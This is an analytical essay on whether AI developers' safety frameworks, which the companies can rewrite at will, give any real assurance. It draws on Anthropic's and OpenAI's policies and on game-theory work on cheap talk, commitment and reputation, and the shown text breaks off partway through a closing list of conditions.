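# Whether AI Safety Commitments a Company Can Change at Will Give Any Assurance

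## What are these commitments, and who can change them?

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish commitments about how they will keep those systems from causing serious harm. The most detailed ones appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do about the results. The developer writes the policy, decides what it means in a given case, and can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Critics say that such a promise gives no assurance, because the company can withdraw it once it becomes inconvenient. Defenders reply that withdrawing it can damage trust, draw public criticism and upset staff, and that these consequences can be serious enough to make a company keep its word.

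Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold, the developer will put stronger protections in place before going further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such thresholds. OpenAI undertakes not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

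The framework was less exact about what OpenAI would do once a model reached a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the April 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI had promised to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but it would decide what was sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

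### How twelve developers came to publish one

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023, based on an idea from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The practice spread after an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

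METR found that all twelve developers included terms for updating their frameworks, but the frameworks differ a good deal in other ways. Nine developers set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. It could set a company back more than any other promise in a framework, since a company that keeps it may have to hold back its models while its rivals continue. Anthropic's first policy included one, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

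### Who approves a change

Anthropic explains how it changes its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, more fully than most companies do. The latest version is 3.4, dated July 8, 2026. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep it to its public mission. Anthropic undertakes to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log, so the public may get no advance notice of a change. Anthropic also does not promise in the amendment clause to give reasons, although most entries in the log include some.

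The officer who proposes changes to the policy also interprets it and approves decisions to develop or release models under it. The Trust has less say over amendments than over some other matters. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model, and its case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report that makes this case. But to delete that requirement from the policy, the board would only have to consult the Trust. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing.

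Many frameworks also have an escape clause, which lets a company relax a commitment in stated circumstances without amending the framework. The usual circumstance is that a rival goes ahead without safeguards. OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab releases a high-risk system, as the news story *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported when the company released the current version of its framework.

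Anthropic now comes at the same problem from the other side. Since a rewrite in February 2026 that dropped its earlier pause commitment, it has set out ambitious safety recommendations for the whole industry and said that it cannot commit to following them alone. It then adds promises that apply only in particular situations, and two of them include a promise to delay:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
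- There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall safety.

These leave out the case where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not promise to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen.

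On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra, and the April 2025 version still appears to be in force. OpenAI may have good reason to revise the framework now, because a company learns what a threshold ought to require when it gets there. It may also be revising the framework because the old promise is starting to constrain it. Only the new text will help outsiders judge between these explanations.

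The terms for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the table below are those that METR recorded in December 2025.

| Developer and version | What it undertakes if safeguards fall short | How it can change or relax the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay, if it is clearly ahead or if all comparable rivals can show strong safety | Board approves after consulting the Trust; new text public by its effective date, with a log of differences |
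| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | No release at the High level, and safeguards during development at the Critical level | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system; rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | States conditions for halting release and for halting development | Includes terms for updating |
| Meta | Will stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Includes terms for updating |
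| xAI | States conditions for halting release, but none for halting development | Includes terms for updating; lists thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" |

The wording of a commitment matters as much as the procedure for changing it. If Meta broke its promise that it "will stop," someone could catch it. xAI's phrase "may utilize" leaves the company so much room that it would rarely need an escape clause or an amendment.

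Some of these companies now publish separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It describes the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, as the foundation. Anthropic likewise says that it will use separate documents to handle legal requirements that differ from its policy. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer still writes the text.

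### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

This report counts a company as reneging on a promise if it acts against the text, or if it changes the text first and then follows the new version. Anthropic undertakes to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Such a review can find a breach, but if the company amended the rule beforehand, there is no breach to find, so it can renege and still have a perfect record of compliance.

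Anthropic's first policy called for a round of safety tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. In its review of the policy's first year, which is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it reported the lapse and judged that it had posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval to six months, on the ground that rushed testing gave worse results. Under the new interval, the late round would have been almost three months early. This is weak evidence of bad faith, since the delay was trivial, the company disclosed it, and the reason for the change is plausible, but it shows that the company could loosen a commitment it had missed.

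The February 2026 rewrite raised the same issue on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that dropping that commitment "broke promises that many people relied upon". Anthropic says it was updating a "living document", the term used in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Mowshowitz is looking at what people were led to expect and Anthropic at the text, so they can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether anyone broke a promise.

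Some revisions have tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve the outside experts who review its risk assessments. The July 2026 revision required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts parts of a published risk report, but it also loosened the policy by reducing the guaranteed readership of the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

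A company can also change a commitment by redefining the condition that triggers it. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and it reworded the definition in both April and July 2026. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could use such edits to keep a threshold permanently out of reach, but Anthropic disclosed in a November securities filing that it had met this one, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

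### Reports, forecasts and constraints

How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the document. Some readers want a report of what the company tests for today and which safeguards it is running. Others want a forecast of what it will probably do next year. Still others want a constraint that will bind the company even when it would prefer to act differently. Anthropic's policy has passages of each type.

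Readers who want to know Anthropic's present practice can consult its Risk Reports, which it has committed to publish every three to six months. They describe the dangers of its models and the protections it has in place. Anthropic could change those protections next month, but that hardly matters to these readers as long as the description was true on its date and the next report records the change.

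The forecasts are in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". In February 2026, for instance, it set itself the goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders whom it rewards for doing so. It gave a target date of January 1, 2027 and said that it had moderate confidence of getting there. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6, 2026. Had it missed, the forecast would have been wrong, but nobody could fairly have accused the company of breaking its word. Readers can learn over time how far to trust forecasts like this one by checking how they turn out. (Anthropic does say that it will strive not to water down goals simply because it cannot reach them, which is itself a mild sort of promise.)

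The promise to delay development when Anthropic is clearly in the lead is a constraint, or at least has the form of one. It makes a difference only when Anthropic would rather continue.

Sentences do not always fit clearly into one type. Anthropic writes that it will keep its future practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This begins like a constraint, but the option to report changes instead makes it closer to a duty to keep the report up to date. Anthropic does add that it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

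A company that can amend its framework at will can still publish honest reports and useful forecasts. Critics of changeable commitments can accept this, because the dispute is mostly about whether the commitments constrain the company. An engineer may join a company because of its pause commitment, and an official may hold off on a new rule because companies have promised to behave. Both need more than a description of what the company plans to do. They need assurance, meaning justified confidence that the company will act as it says, even when doing so is expensive. The surest source of assurance would be a lock, which here means anything outside the company's own will that prevents, delays or penalises a change.

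Companies are still making new promises that they can change at will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in November voluntary and unilateral steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". That same month, Anthropic told investors in an updated prospectus that it may rewrite its scaling policy, according to the news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026). What readers can infer from a promise that a company may withdraw depends first on whether the company loses anything by making or withdrawing it.

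## Why might a promise that can be withdrawn tell us nothing?

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Oliver Habryka, a critic who had long argued for legal limits on AI development, said it had never been much of a commitment. The policy set out conditions for pausing but, in his view, left out the most important one, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think pausing was a good idea. If they did not, they would change the policy.

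His argument applies to any company that can rewrite its own promises. It runs roughly like this:

1. The company's leaders can change the policy whenever they like, without anyone else's consent.
2. Withdrawal is free. The company loses nothing by changing or dropping the promise.
3. When the promise falls due, the leaders will do whatever seems best to them at the time.
4. So the company will pause only if its leaders want to pause at that point, which is what it would have done without a promise.
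5. A company that has no intention of pausing also gains if people believe that it will. Publishing the promise costs it nothing, so it will publish the same promise as everyone else.
6. Therefore the promise does not change what the company will do, and it does not help outsiders predict what the company will do.

The conclusion has two parts, and one could be true without the other. If step 4 is right, the promise does not bind the company. Step 5 is needed to show that it does not inform anyone either. (A weather forecast binds nobody, but people still learn from it.)

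The economics paper *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. A pause commitment fits this definition if the company can withdraw it without consequence, since nobody can check a decision that the company has not yet had to make.

### How far a pledge should move belief

Suppose that 30% of developers are sincere, meaning they intend to pause if their safeguards are not ready, and the other 70% intend to carry on regardless. An official who knows only this should put the chance that any given developer is sincere at 30%. If the developer then publishes a pledge to pause, the official works out the new probability by dividing the share of developers that are sincere and publish a pledge by the share that publish one, sincere or not.

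If every developer publishes, the official still puts the chance that a developer is sincere at 0.30/1.00, or 30%. Making the pledge long, detailed and solemn doesn't change this, because the insincere developers have published one just like it. If something deters half of the insincere developers from publishing, the chance that one who publishes is sincere rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or about 46%. If something deters all of them, only sincere developers publish, and the official can be 100% sure.

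How strongly the promise suggests sincerity therefore depends on how many insincere companies decline to make it. Even if half of them decline, the official should think the developer slightly more likely to be insincere than sincere. For the official to be 90% confident that the developer is sincere, about 95% of insincere companies would have to decline.

A pledge could even be a bad sign, because a careful company might refuse to promise something it may not be able to deliver, while a careless one would promise it readily. If 30% of developers were sincere, and half of those held back for this reason while all of the insincere ones published a pledge, the chance that a company that published a pledge was sincere would fall from 30% to about 18% (0.15/0.85).

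### Why insincere companies would publish the same pledge

Whether a speaker would lie depends on what they want people to believe. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a company, Rayco, that is hiring a worker named Sally. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. In the first version of the example, Sally is happier in whichever job suits her ability, so she tells Rayco the truth. Rayco believes her, although she could lie just as easily and nobody checks what she says.

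In the paper's next version of the example, Sally prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. She will say that she is able whether or not it is true, so Rayco learns nothing from hearing it.

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. A pause pledge does not seem to meet this test. Whether or not a developer will pause, it wants people to believe the pledge, because it would like officials to hold off on new rules and cautious engineers to come and work for it.

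A further test applies to statements about what the speaker will do. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. In their example, two friends want to eat together, and Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to. If he believes her, he will go there, which gives her a reason to go there too.

In a simple race, a pledge to pause gives a developer no new reason to stop, even if others believe it. Rivals may see a chance to overtake the developer, and officials may leave it alone.

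Economists describe the worst case as a prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto work on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack off. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Susan can promise to work hard, but she does better by slacking whether or not Roberto believes her, so he has no reason to rely on the promise. If AI companies are in a race with payoffs like these, a pledge to pause that they can break without penalty will not end the race.

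### Why a sincere company might not follow through

Even a company that makes a promise sincerely may later have good reason to abandon it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyses this problem for governments. The plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, even if the government's goals have not changed and it has made no mistake.

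"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government would like to say that it will never pay for dams there, so that people stay away. But everyone can see that once there are houses on the plain, protecting them will be sensible, so people build there and the government ends up paying for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

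In a simple mathematical model, a government chooses a policy in each of two periods, and what people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. If the government could fix both policies at the start, it would take this effect into account, but if it chooses again in the second period, it will ignore the effect because people have already acted.

The same thing can happen with a pause pledge. Suppose the pledge brings a developer recruits and goodwill worth 10 if people believe it, and pausing would cost 6. Making the promise and keeping it leaves the developer 4 better off. But when the promise falls due, the recruits have already joined. Pausing would still cost 6 and carrying on would cost nothing, so the leaders call off the pause. If people expect this, they do not respond to the pledge, and the developer gets 0 instead of 4.

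In this example the company is worse off because it is free to change its mind, so it would gain from making its promise binding. Kydland and Prescott make a similar point about constitutions. A majority might rationally accept a limit on its power to seize other people's wealth, because people will save and invest more if they know their money is safe.

This means that the official in the earlier example needs more than a developer's sincerity to be assured of a pause. Suppose half the sincere developers would change their minds when the pause fell due. If something had deterred all the insincere developers from publishing, the official could be certain that a developer meant its pledge, but the chance that it would pause would be only 50%. If something had deterred only half of them, the chance would be about 23%.

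The problem can arise even when the people in charge are capable and mean well, because choosing what is best at each moment is enough to produce it. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should not have discretion, though not because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

A company may also change its plan for an innocent reason, such as learning that a safeguard is useless or that a test measures the wrong thing. Kydland and Prescott described a different problem, which arises even when nobody learns anything new. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell the two apart, because a company that wants to escape an expensive promise can usually point to something it has learned since making it.

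Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple enough that people would notice when a policymaker departed from them, and slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before new rules passed by Congress took effect. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, can change on the day the company publishes a new version.

### What it takes to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) considered how people can get others to believe them. He argued that they can gain power over others by giving up some of their own freedom, as long as they do it visibly and cannot undo it.

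He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants the seller to believe he will not go above $16,000. Saying so is useless, since any buyer would say the same. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can now truthfully say he will not pay that much, and he can show the seller why.

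Schelling then points out that the seller could undo the commitment by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. So the strength of a commitment depends on who can cancel it and how hard it is to get them to do so. A company with a changeable commitment is in a weaker position than this buyer, because it can release itself without anyone else's agreement.

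Contracts solve this by giving the power of release to the person who receives the promise. Schelling notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. This right is useful to a company because it would struggle to borrow money if lenders couldn't hold it to its promise to repay.

A promise that no court will enforce can still be backed by reputation. Schelling thought this could be a powerful way to commit, and sometimes the only one available, but it works only if people can see both what someone promised and what happened afterwards. Vague terms undermine it. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked whether it had kept its word, and the promise was not very believable.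 OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk has a similar weakness.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about advanced AI, distinguishes costly signals, which change what a party loses by taking an action, from guarantees, which make the feared action difficult or impossible. A company could use either. It could arrange to lose something if it withdrew its promise, or it could give someone else the power to withdraw it.

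### What costless talk can still do

The weaker part of the objection is its conclusion that a promise carries no information at all if the company gives up nothing by making it. Step 5 assumes that every company wants people to believe the same thing, whatever the truth is. But companies and the public share some interests, so such promises can carry some information.

The classic paper on this question, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), studies a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different. Suppose a developer knows the longest delay it would accept for safety. An official knows only that this limit is between 0 and 12 months, with every length equally likely. The developer wants the official to overestimate the limit by one month, but not by much more, because the official might then plan around a delay the developer could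 not bear.

If the official asks for an exact number, the answer will be worthless, because the official would subtract a month for exaggeration, the developer would add another month to make up for it, and so on. But a less precise question can work. Suppose the developer can answer only "short" or "long", and the official takes "short" to mean less than 4 months and "long" to mean more. The official's best guess is then 2 months if the answer is "short" and 8 months if it is "long".

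A developer that would accept 3 months wants the official to believe 4. It truthfully answers "short" because the official will then guess 2, which is closer to 4 than the guess of 8 that would follow from "long". A developer that would accept 5 months wants the official to believe 6. It truthfully answers "long" because 8 is closer to 6 than 2 is.

The more the developer wants to exaggerate, the less the official learns from the answer. If the developer wants an overestimate of two months, the dividing line falls to 2 months, and "long" covers everything from 2 to 12. If it wants an overestimate of three months, the line falls to zero, so every developer answers "long" and the official learns nothing from the answer.

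Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker in their model always reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem was right.

A listener can always ignore cheap talk without being irrational. If Rayco never listens, Sally might as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, Rayco is right not to listen. But Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect this outcome when the speaker has no reason to lie. They suggest starting from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asking why the speaker would want people to believe them.

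A developer has little reason to lie in its safety framework about which tests it plans to run next quarter if it would run them anyway, but it has more reason to exaggerate how long it would hold back a profitable model. Promises that can be withdrawn without penalty should therefore be most informative about cheap, routine measures and least informative about a long pause while rivals continue development, where people most want assurance.

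A company can also publish its plans without promising to stick to them. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, recommends that companies announce the good things they are doing, partly because this gives them credit and may encourage others to follow. It also recommends that they distinguish their plans from binding commitments. Habryka similarly thought that Anthropic should have described its policy as an internal document shared for transparency, and made clear that it was promising nothing about the future.

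Talk can also help companies coordinate if they would be willing to pause together. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game in which two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag will want to do the same. But it is not self-signalling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits would prefer that the other hunt stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise was not believable. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that talking would help anyway.

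Whether AI companies are more like the stag hunters or the two slackers depends on what they would do if they were sure their rivals would pause. According to GovAI, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. If it meant this, and its rivals agreed, the companies could gain by talking to each other. For such cases, AI Lab Watch suggests that a company commit to a burdensome step on condition that all the other leading developers take it too, and explain what would convince it that they will.

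*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models companies deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. Talking helped them avoid clashes some of the time, but it could not coordinate them completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. AI developers have a fairly large conflict, since each would prefer a pause that began when it was ahead.

Companies in this position may want a law that binds all of them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general AI system and a second company that adapts the system for a particular use. In some cases, a legal minimum for safety leaves both companies better off and makes the technology safer, so both would want the law. (In others, a minimum that is set too low makes the technology less safe than it would be with no regulation.) The two companies share profits, so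 the result may not carry over to competing companies. Still, the model shows how a company could sincerely favour a rule but decline to follow it alone.

### Is withdrawal really free?

Reporting plans and helping rivals coordinate are useful, but people have been asking more of safety frameworks. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI. Rost describes the leading companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems, and as having the weakest institutional design of the six.

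Defenders of these commitments as constraints have to reject a premise of the argument, and the obvious candidate is step 2. Step 1 roughly describes how the policies work. When the publication Obsolete asked Anthropic what a commitment means if the company can walk it back, a spokesperson disputed that the policy "can be updated at any time". The need for board approval may slow a change down, but the board is part of the company, so nobody outside it has a veto. Step 3 assumes that leaders weigh up their options when the time comes, and most defenders would accept that. They reject step 2's claim that dropping the promise leaves a company no worse off than if it had never made it.

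If a developer does lose something by withdrawing its pledge, the size of that loss matters. In the earlier example, the developer would lose 6 by pausing. If it would lose 7 in staff and trust by withdrawing the pledge, it will pause, whether or not it was sincere. If it would lose only 2, it will withdraw. An insincere developer that expects to gain 10 from the pledge and lose 2 later will still publish it, so a loss of this size does not screen out insincere companies either. The same loss of 2 would be enough to make a company keep a promise that set it back by 1, such as publishing a report on time. A changeable commitment might therefore be reliable only when the company gives up little by keeping it.

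Some statements in a framework can also be harder to fake than others. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a speaker who can both talk freely and send messages that the speaker is penalized for falsifying. Companies do something like this when they publish test results that outsiders can check alongside statements of intent that nobody can check. But readers should not trust the intentions because the results are accurate, since a company can describe its present safeguards accurately and still drop its pause commitment next year.

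Critics have some influence over whether a company can withdraw a promise without consequences. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody was asking Anthropic to go through with a senseless pause just because it had said it would, but he thought the company should still answer for breaking its promise, even if breaking it was the right decision. He also quotes Habryka, who thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Holding a company to account in this way is one of the things that can make withdrawing a promise damaging to the company. If everyone accepted that these promises were cheap talk and stopped complaining when companies dropped them, step 2 would become true. Defenders mainly reply that companies have to deal with the same people again, and that those people will remember.

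## When would the cost of lost trust make a company keep its word?

A company that drops a promise usually gains something at once, such as revenue from a model it would otherwise have held back. If people remember, then each year some customers leave, some candidates turn down its job offers and some officials stop believing it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that reneging is impossible or very costly. By that definition, a promise that a company can change at will is a commitment only if those later losses are large enough.

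Economists have a simple condition for this. Call the one-time gain from dropping the promise G, and the loss in each later year L. Most companies care less about next year's money than this year's, so let d be the weight they put on next year relative to this one. If d is 0.9, a loss of 10 next year matters as much as a loss of 9 today, and a loss of 10 the year after matters as much as 8.1 today. The losses never stop, but each counts for less than the one before, so they add up to a finite total of L × d/(1−d). The company may also get away with it, so the total has to be multiplied by p, the chance that people notice the change and punish it. The company will keep its promise if

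G ≤ p × L × d/(1−d)

Suppose G is 50 and L is 10. If punishment is certain and d is 0.9, the company expects to lose 90, so it keeps its promise. If d stays at 0.9 but the chance of punishment, p, is only 0.4, it expects to lose 36 and breaks the promise. It would keep the promise only if p were at least 0.56. If punishment is certain but d is 0.5, the later losses add up to only 10, so the company again breaks its promise.

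The formula assumes that people never forgive the company. If they punished it for only five years, the loss would fall from 90 to about 37, and the company would break its promise.

Even if everyone remembers a broken promise, that won't deter a company with nothing to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied companies that promise high quality when no court will enforce the promise. They assumed that if a company cheated one customer, all the others would soon know and would never trust it again. The company would still cheat if competition had pushed its prices down to its costs, because the future sales it lost would have earned it nothing extra. It keeps its promise only if customers pay a premium that it wants to go on collecting. For an AI developer, L is therefore what it earns from being trusted, which may be very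 little if people use its models only because they are the most capable.

### A prize that makes the future matter less

A company protects its reputation only if it expects to need it. The weight d depends on both the company's patience and how likely next year is to resemble this one. Suppose a company would put a weight of 0.9 on next year if it were sure business would go on as usual, but it thinks there is a 44% chance each year that someone will win the race to build the most powerful AI, after which nobody's trust will matter to it. Then d is 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5, the value at which the promise failed even though punishment was certain.

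At least one developer, Anthropic, seems to think in roughly these terms. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it manages this. A company that believes this also has a larger G, because dropping a pause commitment might win it the race. And if it thinks pausing would put it out of business, it can't expect to benefit from the trust it earned.

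This argument is weaker if the winner would still need other people's cooperation. A company that expected to deal with governments, courts and customers for decades after building very powerful AI would have a reputation to protect.

### The extra penalty for going back on a public statement

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in international crises, where a leader who threatens war may be bluffing. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader keeps choosing whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty imposed by people at home that grows as the public confrontation goes on. The growing penalty lets each side learn over time whether the other would really rather fight than settle. In the model, the side with the stronger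 domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

An audience cost is the part of a company's loss of reputation that comes from breaking a promise, rather than from the act itself. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Even if it had never promised anything, people might trust it less because they have learned how it treats risk. Say the company would lose 20 this way, but 35 if it had promised not to do it. The audience cost is the extra 15. The promise adds only that 15 to the company's reasons for restraint, because fear of losing the 20 would have restrained it anyway. So a company's troubles after it drops a commitment are poor evidence of an audience cost, unless there is some way to tell what would have happened to a company that had never made the commitment.

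Researchers have tested in experiments whether people impose this extra penalty. If they do, the penalty can make a promise informative as well as binding. *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* describes the standard version of the theory, in which leaders foresee the penalty, so only those who place a high value on fighting start a crisis. The insincere developer in the earlier example, which stood to gain 10 from publishing a pledge, would not publish it if it expected to lose 15 later.

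Companies have some control over how large the penalty for breaking their word is. In Fearon's account, leaders make themselves more believable by putting more at stake in public. A developer that calls its framework a "living document" reduces the penalty by telling readers to expect changes, which gives them less reason to feel let down when one comes.

### Why a good record may prove little

A company's record of keeping its promises is evidence of its sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would have behaved differently. Economists worked this out using a story about shops.

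A chain has the only shop in each of several towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can respond by sharing the market or by starting a price war, which would lose it money. Its only reason to fight is to scare off later rivals. The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that in the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain will not fight there. The last rival knows this and will enter whatever the chain did before. The chain therefore has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

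The result changes if rivals have a small doubt about the chain's motives. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, supposed that the chain might be a tough one that enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain can then benefit from acting tough. But if it gives in even once, everybody knows it is ordinary, and every later rival enters.

In one of their examples, the rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that the chain is tough, and each will enter if it thinks a price war is less than 50% likely. While more than four towns remain, even an ordinary chain would fight, so nobody enters. When three remain, a rival enters, and an ordinary chain fights only one time in three. If the chain fights, the remaining rivals raise their estimate that it is tough from 10% to 25%. If it gives in, their estimate drops to zero and stays there. Even if the rivals had initially thought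 there was only one chance in a thousand that the chain was tough, they would have stayed out while more than ten towns remained.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, got similar results by assuming that rivals suspect the chain of following a fixed rule. They thought this suspicion reasonable, partly because a company is made up of many people with their own preferences and may not act as a single rational decision-maker. They also found that a reputation is worth more to a company that can use it sooner and more often.

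In the AI case, a sincere developer takes the place of the tough chain and an insincere one takes the place of the ordinary chain. The insincere developer will publish its test results on time and answer its critics, because these are easy ways to stay trusted. The public benefits from this behaviour but can't tell from it which kind a developer is. Since both kinds keep their easy promises, a record of keeping them doesn't change the chance that a developer is sincere, which was 30% in the earlier example. If a promise that is hard to keep then falls due, and all the sincere developers keep it but only a third of the insincere ones do, the chance that a developer that kept it is sincere rises to 56%.

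In the shop models, the chain is more tempted to give in as fewer towns remain. A sudden rise in G should have much the same effect, because an insincere company weighs what it can gain today against what it could gain later by being trusted. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) also describes when people who have earned trust through reliable service benefit from exploiting it.

A company that cares little enough about the future won't bother to pretend. Kreps and Wilson found that an ordinary chain store that cares this little gives in to its first challenger. The cut-off is the condition given above, where G is the cost of a price war and L is the profit from a town without a rival. A developer that starts to expect a decisive prize may therefore break its word the first time keeping it is expensive, even after years of good behaviour.

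These models may exaggerate how well reputation works. Kreps and Wilson admit that a reputation is easy to destroy in their model, which makes it more valuable. A real company can often explain a broken promise and keep most of its reputation, so it has less reason to keep the next one.

Meeting the condition above makes it possible for reputation to work but does not guarantee it, because the outcome also depends on what people expect. When Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the chain would face new rivals forever, a similar condition was enough to sustain an outcome in which the chain would fight every rival, so none entered. But in another possible outcome, every rival entered and the chain never fought. In the case of AI, the second outcome would be that the public expects companies to drop their promises. A company that drops one then loses no trust, because nobody trusted it to begin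 with, and the public turns out to be right.

### What has to be in place

For lost trust to hold a company to its word, there has to be:

- A clear promise, unlike OpenAI's undertaking to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.
- A visible change. Somebody outside has to notice when the company departs from the text or weakens it, which may be hard if it rewrites a long document.
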